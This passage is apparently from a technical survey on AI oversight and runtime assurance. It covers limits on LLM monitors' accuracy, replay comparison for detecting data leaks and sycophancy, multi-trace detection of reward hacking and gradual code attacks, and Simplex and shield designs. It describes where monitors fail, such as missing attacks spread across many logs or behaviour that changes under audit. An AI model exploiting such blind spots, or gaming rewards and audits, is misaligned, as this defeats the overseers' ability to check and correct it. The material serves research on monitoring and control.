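Let P₀ be the distribution of logs when nothing leaks and P₁ the distribution when another customer's data leaks. The monitor either approves or blocks each log. Its balanced accuracy, BA, is the average of the share of clean logs it approves and the share of leaking logs it blocks, so tossing a coin scores ½. The total variation distance between the distributions is

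TV(P₀, P₁) = the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over all sets of logs A.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The bound is

BA ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

For the proof, let A be the set of logs that the monitor approves. It approves a share P₀(A) of the clean logs and blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of the leaking ones, so

BA = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

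By definition, the last bracket is at most TV. A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of deterministic monitors, so it cannot exceed the bound either. To reach the bound, a monitor must approve exactly the logs that are more probable under P₀ than under P₁.

The inequality is classical. Xu's contribution is to use it to distinguish between evidence that is absent from the log and evidence that a monitor misses. If TV is 0.2, no monitor can exceed 60 percent accuracy, however capable it is. But the bound depends on the two distributions, so some leaks can be detected from a single run even though noninterference is a claim about two.

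Xu tested this with an assistant that answers requests for personal details, using 40 kinds of detail. The assistant states the customer's own value in a clean run and someone else's in a leaking run. When a fair coin decides which of two equally plausible values belongs to the customer, clean and leaking logs have the same distribution, so TV = 0. Xu then raised TV by replacing a growing share of the leaked values with the wrong kind of data, such as a blood group instead of an address.

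Nine language models served as monitors, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At TV = 0 they all scored about 50 percent, which no model can beat. At TV = 1 they averaged only 60.9 percent, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value suited the requested field scored 100. Adding one sentence that told the models to make this check raised the average of seven of them from 58.9 to 83.8 percent, so most of the shortfall came from the lack of this instruction. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better at TV = 1.

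### Running the system again

A second run can supply the missing information. The overseer repeats the request with different private data for the other customer and blocks the answer if the stated value changes. Xu tested the second run and this comparison rule separately and together.

| What the monitor has | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
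| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

The models had to predict the value the second run would contain. They were right 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among the four possible values. They mostly repeated the value they had just read.

The average accuracy of monitors with only one run stayed between 49.6 and 50.3 percent as logs grew from 2 to 64 turns of conversation. Xu also used logs from a real bug in a production inference server, where accuracy rose from 51.0 percent with one run to 92.6 percent with two runs and the rule.

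The remedy was less reliable for sycophancy, where a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion. Two runs with opposite user opinions and a comparison rule averaged 83.9 percent, but individual models ranged from 50 to 100 percent. An overseer who has tested the method on data leaks would still have to test it on sycophancy. For sandbagging and awareness of being evaluated, Xu offers an analogy but no measurements.

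An earlier version of the experiment shows how tests of this kind can go wrong. Two language models had approved all 40 of its scenarios as impossible to judge from one run. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave the monitors a clue. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

A comparison is most informative when only one thing changes between the runs. *CascadeLedger* (2026) applies this to systems that decide when to pay for a call to a larger model. It replays a run with the same query, budget and random seed, but changes one piece of information that the system should not yet have. If the system then acts differently, that information influenced it, even if the log shows no access to the information.

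Many deployed systems cannot repeat a run so exactly. Sampling and small numerical differences change the wording from one run to the next, so a difference between two answers may be due to chance, and the overseer has to compare frequencies. Suppose the assistant offers client B a discount in half of all runs when A's file contains one figure, and in a fraction ½ + ε of runs when it contains another. After k replays, the observed fraction typically differs from the true one by about 1/(2√k). This error must be smaller than ε for the overseer to detect the difference, so k must be on the order of 1/ε². Detecting a gap of ten percentage points takes roughly a hundred replays for each version of the file, and a gap of one point takes roughly ten thousand. Xu proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If every answer is possible with either version of the file,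 no finite number of replays gives certainty.

Large effects need far fewer replays. In the leak experiment, each replay drew the other customer's value from four possibilities, so a leak stayed hidden only if every draw was the same, which has probability 1/4 for two replays and 1/64 for four. Monitors that compared only the requested value scored 88.4 percent with two replays and 99.3 percent with four, close to the theoretical 87.5 and 99.2.

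The overseer must also decide which parts of the answers to compare. Comparing only the requested value caught 99.7 percent of leaks in that value but only 1.4 percent of leaks in a detail mentioned in passing, and it flagged 0.9 percent of clean runs. Comparing the whole answer caught 90.4 percent of the leaks in passing details but flagged 75.7 percent of clean runs, because harmless changes of wording also count as differences.

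More replays do not remove this conflict. Suppose an answer has 100 parts that vary independently, each equally likely to carry the leak and each changing harmlessly in 10 percent of replays. By Xu's formula, an overseer who blocks on any difference does best by comparing nine or ten parts, for a balanced accuracy of only about 52 percent. Reducing the harmless variation is more promising, for example by comparing the prices in two emails and ignoring the wording.

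### Claims about probabilities

The claim "fewer than one run in a thousand leaks data" describes the distribution that runs are drawn from, so no single run can make it true or false.

Clarkson and Schneider make a similar distinction for response times. "The mean response time in each run is below one second" is a property of individual runs, whereas "the mean over all runs is below one second" depends on all the runs together. No finite set of slow runs logically refutes the second claim, because enough fast runs could still bring the mean down. Evidence for or against it therefore has to be statistical.

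The probabilities of outputs can also reveal information about a secret when the set of possible outputs does not. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) describes a program with several threads that take turns at random and write to a public output. The secret affects how many steps each thread takes, and a thread with more steps is more likely to finish last and determine the output. An observer who sees the output once learns something about the secret but cannot be sure of it. Probabilistic noninterference forbids this by requiring each publicly visible pattern to have the same probability whatever the secret is. According to *HyperPCTL* (2018), standard logics for probabilistic systems refer to only one path at a time, so they cannot express many such requirements.

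### Searching many runs for patterns

Overseers often have a large archive of logs but cannot run the system again. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces*, propose combining evidence from many runs. As Xu reports, they argue that judges reading one log at a time provably miss some failures, and they demonstrate their method on sets of 10 to 600 logs. They look for misuse spread over several runs and for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task.

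A pattern in a few logs may be chance. *Insights Generator* (2026), which uses AI agents to analyse collections of logs, instructs them not to generalise from fewer than 20 logs in a comparison and to report high confidence only above 100. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and by the 1/ε² calculation, a hundred logs are far too few to detect a one-percentage-point difference.

A monitor given more logs may still miss the pattern. Xu cites work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which monitors that received more of a codebase's history still missed many harmful changes spread over many contributions. Adding a monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93 to 47 percent.

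An archive also contains only the situations that happened to occur. Suppose that, in 600 logs, the assistant makes fewer mistakes in sessions marked as audits. The mark may change its behaviour, or auditors may set easier tasks. Repeating the same tasks with and without the mark could distinguish between these explanations, but the overseer would need access to the system as well as its logs.

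## Simplex architectures: how checks at each step can cover a whole run

Some safety claims require comparing many runs, but "the vehicle never hits an obstacle" is an ordinary safety property, and the Simplex architecture is one way to design a machine so that every run obeys it. The architecture requires no proof about the controller that normally steers the machine, which can therefore be a neural network or a human. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues recount in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

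### Three parts and a switching rule

The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. The backup controller is simple and trusted, and often does little more than stop the machine. The decision module reads the machine's state and selects which controller's command takes effect.

The decision module checks that the machine is in a recoverable state, from which the backup controller can still keep it safe. Checking only that the machine is safe at the moment is not enough, because an accident may already be unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no braking can prevent the crash.

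The office assistant can get into a similar position. Suppose it has paid out 700 dollars today, and its backup is to make no more payments, which normally keeps it under the cap of 1,000 dollars. If it has already scheduled a 400-dollar payment for the evening and cannot cancel it, the state is no longer recoverable, even though the total paid so far is within the cap.

Let K be a set of recoverable states, s the current state and a the command that the advanced controller proposes. A model of the machine predicts the state f(s, a) one control period later. The switching rule is

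apply a if f(s, a) ∈ K; otherwise apply the backup command b(s).

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to do this check. The module can simulate the machine for one period, compute every state the machine could reach in that time, or test the current state against a smaller set that leaves room for the largest possible change in one period.

### The induction and its premises

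The set K must contain no unsafe state, and the backup controller must keep the system inside K, meaning that if s ∈ K, then f(s, b(s)) ∈ K. Safety for the whole run then follows by induction.

1. The run starts in K.
2. Suppose the state at some step is in K. If the decision module allows the advanced command, the next state is in K because the module has checked it. If the module refuses, the backup command takes effect, and the next state is in K by the second property.
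3. Every state of the run is therefore in K, so none is unsafe.

The argument does not depend on what the advanced controller proposes, so it applies to every run that starts in K and still holds if engineers replace that controller. In the notation used earlier, it establishes R(S) ⊆ P, where P is the rule that the machine never enters an unsafe state. This is an all-runs certificate built from next-step certificates, with no time limit and no probability of failure.

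However, it rests on six premises:

- The run starts in a recoverable state.
- The set K really has the two properties.
- The model predicts what the machine will do, or allows for its own errors.
- The sensors report the true state.
- The decision module finishes its check and switches in time.
- The backup controller works when the module calls on it.

As with the assumptions in an assurance case, a log of passed checks cannot establish these premises.

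### A vehicle that approaches an obstacle

A vehicle moves towards a fixed obstacle at 10 m/s. The control period is 0.1 seconds, the advanced controller may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and deceleration c stops in a distance of v²/(2c).

If the advanced controller accelerates for one period, the vehicle covers

10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m

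and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 m to stop. The decision module should therefore allow the command only if the gap is at least 1.01 + 10.40, or about 11.4 m.

This calculation also shows why the module has to look one period ahead. At a gap of 11 m, the current state is recoverable, because stopping from 10 m/s takes only 10 m. But after one period of acceleration the vehicle would be 9.99 m from the obstacle and need 10.40 m to stop.

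At a gap of 12 m, the module allows the command and can issue a next-step certificate with 0.59 m to spare. The certificate is false if any one of several premises is slightly wrong.

| What is true of the vehicle | Gap the module should require |
|---|---|
| All premises hold | 11.4 m |
| The distance sensor reads 0.6 m too long | 12.01 m |
| The switch to the brakes comes one period late | 12.9 m |
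| The brakes give 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 14.0 m |

With the weaker brakes, the certificate issued at 12 m is false, even though it was computed correctly. If the backup controller takes over after that step, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. Refusing the command would not have prevented the collision, because stopping from 10 m/s now takes 12.5 m. The vehicle had become unrecoverable earlier in the run, while its checks were still passing.

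Engineers can guard against this by using 4 m/s² in the calculation, but the backup controller then intervenes earlier, even when the brakes are good. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues recommend models that include a range of possible errors, and warn that a guarantee is invalid when the machine deviates significantly from its model.

### Premises in practice

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested a controller for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They estimated the recoverable set by simulating the backup controller from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path.

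They then ran the whole system in a robot simulator on a track with sharp corners. The advanced controller was a neural network whose training they had deliberately cut short. On its own, it strayed up to 2.753 m from the path. With Simplex, the largest deviation was 0.936 m, within the limit but well above 0.681 m. The team attributes the difference to sharp turns that the earlier simulations had not covered. The estimate behind the switching rule was wrong for this track, and the robot stayed within the limit because the limit left room for error.

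Nesti and colleagues used real hardware, including a pendulum that a motor keeps upright by turning a horizontal arm. They estimated the recoverable set mathematically and switched to the backup controller when the current state left it. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, because a single bad command could take the pendulum beyond recovery. They omitted the prediction because computing time was limited, their estimate of the set was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. This replaces the check that step 2 of the induction needs with a record of successful runs, though that may be sensible for a laboratory pendulum.

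The pendulum's timing is also tight. Its control period is 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured control cycles took 3.976 milliseconds, so the decision module also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. Both controllers run on one computer, so a hypervisor divides it into isolated parts to protect the backup controller from crashes and attacks on the network's side.

Their second machine was a rover that drives along a corridor and has to slow down or stop near obstacles. The team used experiments to set the distances at which it does this, because its wheels slipped on the floor. They kept the side distances short, since larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by noting that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. Safety at the sides then depends on the untrusted controller, a dependence that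 a Simplex architecture is supposed to avoid. When a simulated attack doubled the speed the network commanded, the rover still finished the course without a collision, but one successful run is much weaker evidence than a proof.

### Storing a checked plan

Proving that a backup controller works from every state in K can be very difficult for a complex machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for this proof. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control.) Their system always keeps a backup plan that it has already checked. At each step:

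1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup controller extends the command into a full plan. The plan ends in something the machine can do forever, such as standing still or flying in circles.
3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to check that the whole plan is safe. If it is, the new plan replaces the stored one.
4. The machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

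If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the old plan. The induction now shows that the stored plan is always safe, because the first plan is safe, the module replaces it only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after the machine carries out the first command. The backup controller can therefore be wrong without endangering the machine.

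A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the advanced controller would never control the system. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the advanced controller keeps full control. The advanced controller's commands must always be recoverable, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

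One test of black-box Simplex used simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards each other from the edge of a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks derived from a drone collision avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When these networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of them came within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With black-box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, and 15 aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

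Black-box Simplex also intervened less than the original system. Both kept four aircraft safe, but the original system kept them 5,342 feet apart, while black-box Simplex kept them 1,600 feet apart and so let them fly closer to their intended routes. In another test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle without colliding, and the module rejected ten proposed plans during the crossing.

Mehmood and colleagues state that the design still requires an accurate model. A margin of half a foot is enough in a simulation that follows the model exactly, but a gust of wind could easily use it up. To allow for such errors, the module can check all the positions the machines might reach instead of one predicted path. For seven robots, each check took about two milliseconds.

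### Handing control back

In the traditional design, the backup controller stays in control once it has taken over, so the machine is safe but may never finish its task. Phan and colleagues add a rule for returning control. The module can simulate the advanced controller for a number of steps and return control if none of them would trigger another switch, or it can wait until the machine is well inside the recoverable set. The choice affects how often the controllers switch but not safety, because the switching rule still checks each command.

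While the backup controller is in charge, their system also retrains the neural network. It simulates what the network would have done and penalises commands that would have led to an unrecoverable state. Of 10,000 runs of a simulated rover among obstacles, 456 triggered a switch to the backup controller. The team also tested the original and retrained networks without any protection, running each from 1,000 starting points. Retraining cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The retrained network still needs the decision module because of those eight runs.

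The same researchers simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The pump cannot remove insulin after an overdose, so the backup controller can only switch it off. A state is recoverable only if switching off the pump would keep the patient's blood sugar from falling too low. With a deliberately undertrained network, 250 of the first 400 runs triggered a switch to the backup controller. The network was retrained during those runs, and none of the remaining 9,600 triggered a switch. These results assume that both controllers have access to the patient's full state, and Phan and colleagues note that reconstructing it from incomplete measurements is prone to error.

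Returning control too cautiously can remove the benefit of the advanced controller. Jäger and colleagues kept their delivery robot on the backup controller for 12.45 seconds after each switch, the longest time that controller had needed to stabilise it in their simulations. On the track with sharp corners, their fully trained network averaged 0.730 m/s by itself but exceeded the 1 m limit. With Simplex it stayed within the limit but averaged 0.492 m/s, barely faster than the backup controller's 0.490 m/s.

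### Checking a certificate just ahead of the machine

Engineers can also prove safety with one of the barrier functions introduced earlier, if its conditions hold throughout the safe region. These functions are often neural networks themselves, and checking the conditions everywhere can take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check the function during the run, and only in the states the machine could soon reach.

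At each observation, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach within a set time. This calculation requires the limits on the controller's commands, such as the maximum acceleration, but not the details of how the controller works. If the region contains no unsafe state, the run continues. Otherwise, the monitor finds the edge of the certified region between the machine and the unsafe states, and checks the function's conditions there. A violation triggers a warning, which can activate a backup controller.

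The monitor must give the backup controller enough warning to act. If the monitor observes the machine every Δ seconds and the backup controller needs T seconds to act, the monitor must check 2Δ + T seconds ahead and finish each check within Δ seconds. One Δ covers the time the check takes, and the other covers the time until the next result. For the vehicle in the braking example, T would be about two seconds, the time it needs to stop.

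Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, starting from 323 random states. A check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the control period was 100 milliseconds. For one of the barrier functions, a conventional check of the whole space had not finished after two hours.

The results depended heavily on how far ahead the monitor checked. For one barrier function known to be faulty, the monitor found a fault in 5 of the 323 runs when it checked four seconds ahead, and in 181 of them when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A shorter lookahead covers a smaller region, which often does not include the places where the function is wrong. A run without a warning therefore shows only that the function was adequate near the path the machine took, not that it is correct.

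This result is weaker than the one from the Simplex induction. A passed Simplex check means the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, but a passed lookahead check covers only a limited time, after which the monitor must check again. Henzinger and colleagues also point out that a backup controller may not react in time if the machine is already close to the edge of the certified region.

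### The F-16 ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS levelled the wings, pulled the aircraft up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

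The system has one backup manoeuvre: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at five times the force of gravity. It continuously predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow and takes over when that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain on its digital map. Engineers therefore did not have to calculate the whole recoverable set in advance, and pilots know the manoeuvre from their training.

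The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

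These priorities limit the guarantee. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow, its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or a supporting component has failed. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The induction covers only the parts of a flight in which none of these conditions holds and the pilot does not intervene.

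Auto GCAS nevertheless has an impressive record. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in late 2014, when the Air Force had just begun to install the system, and that the system saved two others within four months.

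These figures are good evidence that the system saves lives, but they do not give a failure rate. They leave out the crashes it failed to prevent, its needless interventions and the hours flown. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, which is a claim about its capability and not a count of outcomes.

### What aviation guidance adds

The Simplex proof takes its premises for granted, so aviation guidance asks for evidence that they hold. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, set out preliminary recommendations from NASA for civil aircraft. Among other things, engineers should

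- derive the monitored rules from a safety analysis and from requirements that experts have validated;
- make sure that whatever disables the main function does not also disable the monitor or the backup;
- confirm that the monitor receives valid and trusted inputs;
- verify that the backup is safe from any state in which it might take over;
- check that the aircraft will operate in the conditions that the designers assumed.

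The effort should match the worst outcome the monitor is meant to prevent. Engineers must also analyse the hazards the monitor itself introduces, such as a needless switch at a bad moment.

Taken literally, the recommendation to verify the backup would rule out black-box Simplex, whose backup controller is unverified. A regulator might still accept the design by treating the stored plan as the backup, since the decision module has checked that plan. The decision module and its model would then need to be verified instead of the backup controller.

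Brat and Pai also insist that engineers continue to test and verify the main function. They say this differs from ASTM F3269-21, a 2021 industry standard that supports runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the traditional development process. The standard also says that engineers must not use runtime assurance to make up for poor design, which narrows the disagreement. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines a Simplex architecture with testing and formal verification for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models.

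The braking example supports this advice. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the decision module will allow the vehicle to come too close to the obstacle. An advanced controller that never goes within 20 m of the obstacle at that speed would still be safe, but only tests of that controller could give engineers reason to expect it to keep that distance.

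## Shields: guarantees for every controller behind a filter

A Simplex architecture switches control to a single backup controller when the advanced controller's command is too risky. A shield usually interferes less. It computes which actions are safe in the current situation and lets the controller choose among them.

### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre flows out every second, and one to two litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning program should find an energy-saving way to run the tank without breaking these rules while it experiments.

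Shield synthesis starts from two automata. One tracks the rule, including how long ago the valve last changed. The other is a rough model of the tank that lists every possible level change after each action, without probabilities. Software combines them into a game in which the environment picks any outcome the model allows, the controller picks an action, and the controller loses if it breaks the rule.

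The software then computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. It begins with W₀, all states in which the rule is still intact, and repeatedly removes the states from which the environment can force a way out:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : for every observation l there is an action a with next(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}.

The game has finitely many states, so the removals eventually stop, and the remaining states form W. The shield permits an action exactly when it leads to a state in W. Safety follows by the same induction as for Simplex, because a run that starts in W stays there and every state in W has at least one permitted action.

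For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add six litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds four litres, because closing it commits the tank to three seconds without inflow. A filter that intervened only when the next step would break the rule could be too late, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. If the valve opens at 95 litres, it must stay open for three seconds, and the tank may overflow.

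Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield enforces the rule and blocks only the actions it must. In at least one environment that fits the model, each blocked action would have a positive chance of leading to a violation, whatever the controller did afterwards. But if the real tank does something the model excludes, the controller wins under the game's rules, and the guarantee no longer applies.

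They tested shields in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The tasks were two small grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the tank. The shielded learners broke none of the rules, even while exploring, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. Most shielded learners also learned faster than the unshielded ones.

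However, the guarantee holds only while the shield is in place. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Snake with and without a shield, and in most experiments the agents trained with a shield learned less safe policies. One likely reason is that blocking an action also prevents the penalty that would teach the agent to avoid it, although the problem remained when the shield reported penalties for blocked actions. An agent's safe behavior with a shield is therefore poor evidence that it would behave safely without one.

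### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. If every email has a tiny chance of reaching the wrong person, the office assistant can send none. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. They add probabilities to the model and compute, for each action, the lowest chance of a later violation that the controller could still achieve after taking it. The shield permits action a if

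c × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest available action,

where c is a number between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, if the safest action carries a risk of 1 percent, the shield permits anything up to 2 percent. At least one action always passes. In a version of Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse with robots, shielded learners committed fewer violations and performed better than unshielded ones.

But a limit on each step does not limit the risk of the whole run. If a shield allows every step to add a 1 percent chance of harm, a controller that uses this allowance 100 times does harm with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, confirmed that shields of this type can exceed the intended limit. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the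 next state.)

They also proved that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both keep the total risk within the limit and leave every safe controller alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the controller to room A or room B. Each room offers a harmless action and one that is certain to do harm, and the permitted risk is 50 percent. A controller that does harm in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that does harm in both is not. When the shield sees a harmful action in room A, it has no information about what the controller would have done in room B.

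A shield that permits any action an acceptable controller might have taken would permit the harmful action in both rooms. Each run would then be consistent with some acceptable controller, even though the actual controller does harm every time. The risk depends on all possible runs, but the shield observes only one.

One solution is to decide in advance where to allow the risk, for example only in room A. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs by adding one permitted choice at a time and checking after each addition that the total risk stays within the limit. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that did harm in 24 percent of runs without a shield. With a limit of 20 percent, a shield that applied a threshold to each step blocked nothing, so the risk stayed at 24 percent. A classical shield eliminated the risk but permitted only 21 percent of the proposed actions. The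 shield built from logs permitted 66 percent and kept the risk at 20 percent.

Such a shield must not change during a run. Heck and colleagues showed that updating it at every step can allow an unsafe controller, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself. For example, the shield could start permitting the harm in room A when a run is in that room, and in another run it could start permitting the harm in room B.

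*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dilemma by requiring more information from the controller. The controller starts with a risk budget and must specify before each step how it will divide what is left among the possible next states. In the example, it could assign a budget of 100 percent to room A and none to room B, for an average of 50 percent. Because this division is fixed before the coin toss, the shield can admit exactly the safe controllers. The method also replaces exact probabilities with ranges learned from samples, and the guarantee then holds with a chosen confidence.

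### Which rules a filter can enforce

Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some run breaks it even though every finite prefix of that run could still be extended into a compliant run. A monitor that never stops compliant runs therefore cannot stop this one.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a stronger type of filter, the edit automaton, which can also hold actions back and insert new ones. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017) gives the example of an app that must release the media player before it stops. If the app tries to stop without doing so, the edit automaton inserts the release first. An edit automaton can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For the rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", it holds each payment back until the confirmation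 arrives, then lets both through.

That does not work for an agent whose tool calls take effect immediately. Ray studies gates that must allow, block or replace each call before it takes effect. A gate enforces a rule if no run that passes through it breaks the rule and it leaves runs that already comply unchanged. For the payment rule, a gate that allows the payment cannot take it back if no confirmation comes, and a gate that blocks it may change a run that would have complied.

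Ray's Theorem 1 says that a gate can enforce a rule exactly when two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property that at least one run satisfies.
- The gate's memory is sufficient to recognise whether the run so far is free of violations.

In Ray's model, this memory consists of a finite automaton, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, such as one for each recipient and day. It is enough to enforce the office assistant's payment cap and revocation rule. Letting the gate substitute actions does not increase the set of rules it can enforce.

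The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to questions such as "is this text confidential?", and Ray deals separately with judges that make mistakes. The theorem also assumes that blocking a call never breaks the rule. Not sending an email breaks none of the assistant's three rules, so Ray's gate only has to recognise violations. The shield for the water tank has to plan ahead, because leaving the valve as it is can flood the tank.

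It can be easier to enforce a set of rules than to work out what they forbid. Ray proved that no program can always decide whether a set of rules forbids anything if the rules can use two counters that go both up and down. A program can decide this if the counters only go up and have fixed limits, as with spending caps. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) adds that monitors generally cannot enforce policies that require comparing several runs, such as noninterference.

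### Turning an agent into a small model

All these results require a model of the environment, but nobody has an exact model of a company's mailbox or file system. Baheri and Wei build an approximate one from logs. They replace the agent's transcript, which can grow without limit, with a short list of yes-or-no facts called predicates. For the office assistant, these might be "has read a confidential file", "the user has confirmed this payment" and "access is revoked". Three predicates allow only eight situations. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which stops the task and hands it to a human.

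The certificate depends on four assumptions:

- **The Markov assumption.** Once the predicates and the chosen call are known, the rest of the transcript says nothing more about what happens next. The predicate "the user has confirmed a payment" would probably violate this, because the effect of paying depends on which payment the user confirmed.
- **Irreversibility.** Harm counts as permanent, so a later refund does not make a run safe again.
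- **A safe stop.** HALT is always available and always leads to safety. This would be false for an assistant that had already scheduled a payment over the cap and could not cancel it.
- **Independence from the controller.** The environment responds to a call in the same way whoever makes it. A supplier who inflated invoices after noticing that the assistant ran on a careless model would violate this.

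Engineers must also list every possible outcome of each call in each situation. They do not need to know how probable the outcomes are, but the guarantee fails if they leave one out.

### From logs to a bound

The logs show how often each outcome followed a given call in a given situation. These frequencies are only estimates, so Baheri and Wei surround each of them with a confidence set. It contains every probability distribution over the listed outcomes whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most

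β = √[(2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)],

where n is the number of observations used, k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of combinations of situation and call, and δ is the permitted chance that any of the sets misses the truth.

The engineers have to fix n before looking at the logs, and the method uses exactly the first n observations. Otherwise the sample could be biased. For example, an agent might repeat a call until it fails and then avoid it, so the amount of data would depend on the outcomes. If a combination has fewer than n observations, its set contains every distribution over the listed outcomes. If harm is on the list, this includes a distribution in which harm is certain.

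The next step, robust value iteration, computes the worst risk that is compatible with these sets. Let V₀(s) be 1 if situation s is already harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful situation keeps the value 1, and a stopped task keeps the value 0. For every other situation, the risk within k steps is

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls a, max over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where C(s, a) is the confidence set and the sum runs over the possible next situations s′. The calculation assumes that the controller always picks the most dangerous permitted call and that the environment has the most dangerous probabilities the data allow.

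To see how cautious this is, suppose that a call has two possible outcomes, "continue" and "harm", and that harm never occurred in 1,000 observations. With R = 200 and δ = 0.05, the total difference β is 0.134, so half of it, 6.7 percent, can move from "continue" to "harm". If the agent can make the call ten times in a row, the bound on the probability of harm is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take roughly 170,000 observations without harm. In practice, the shield would forbid the call or allow it only in situations where harm is not a possible outcome.

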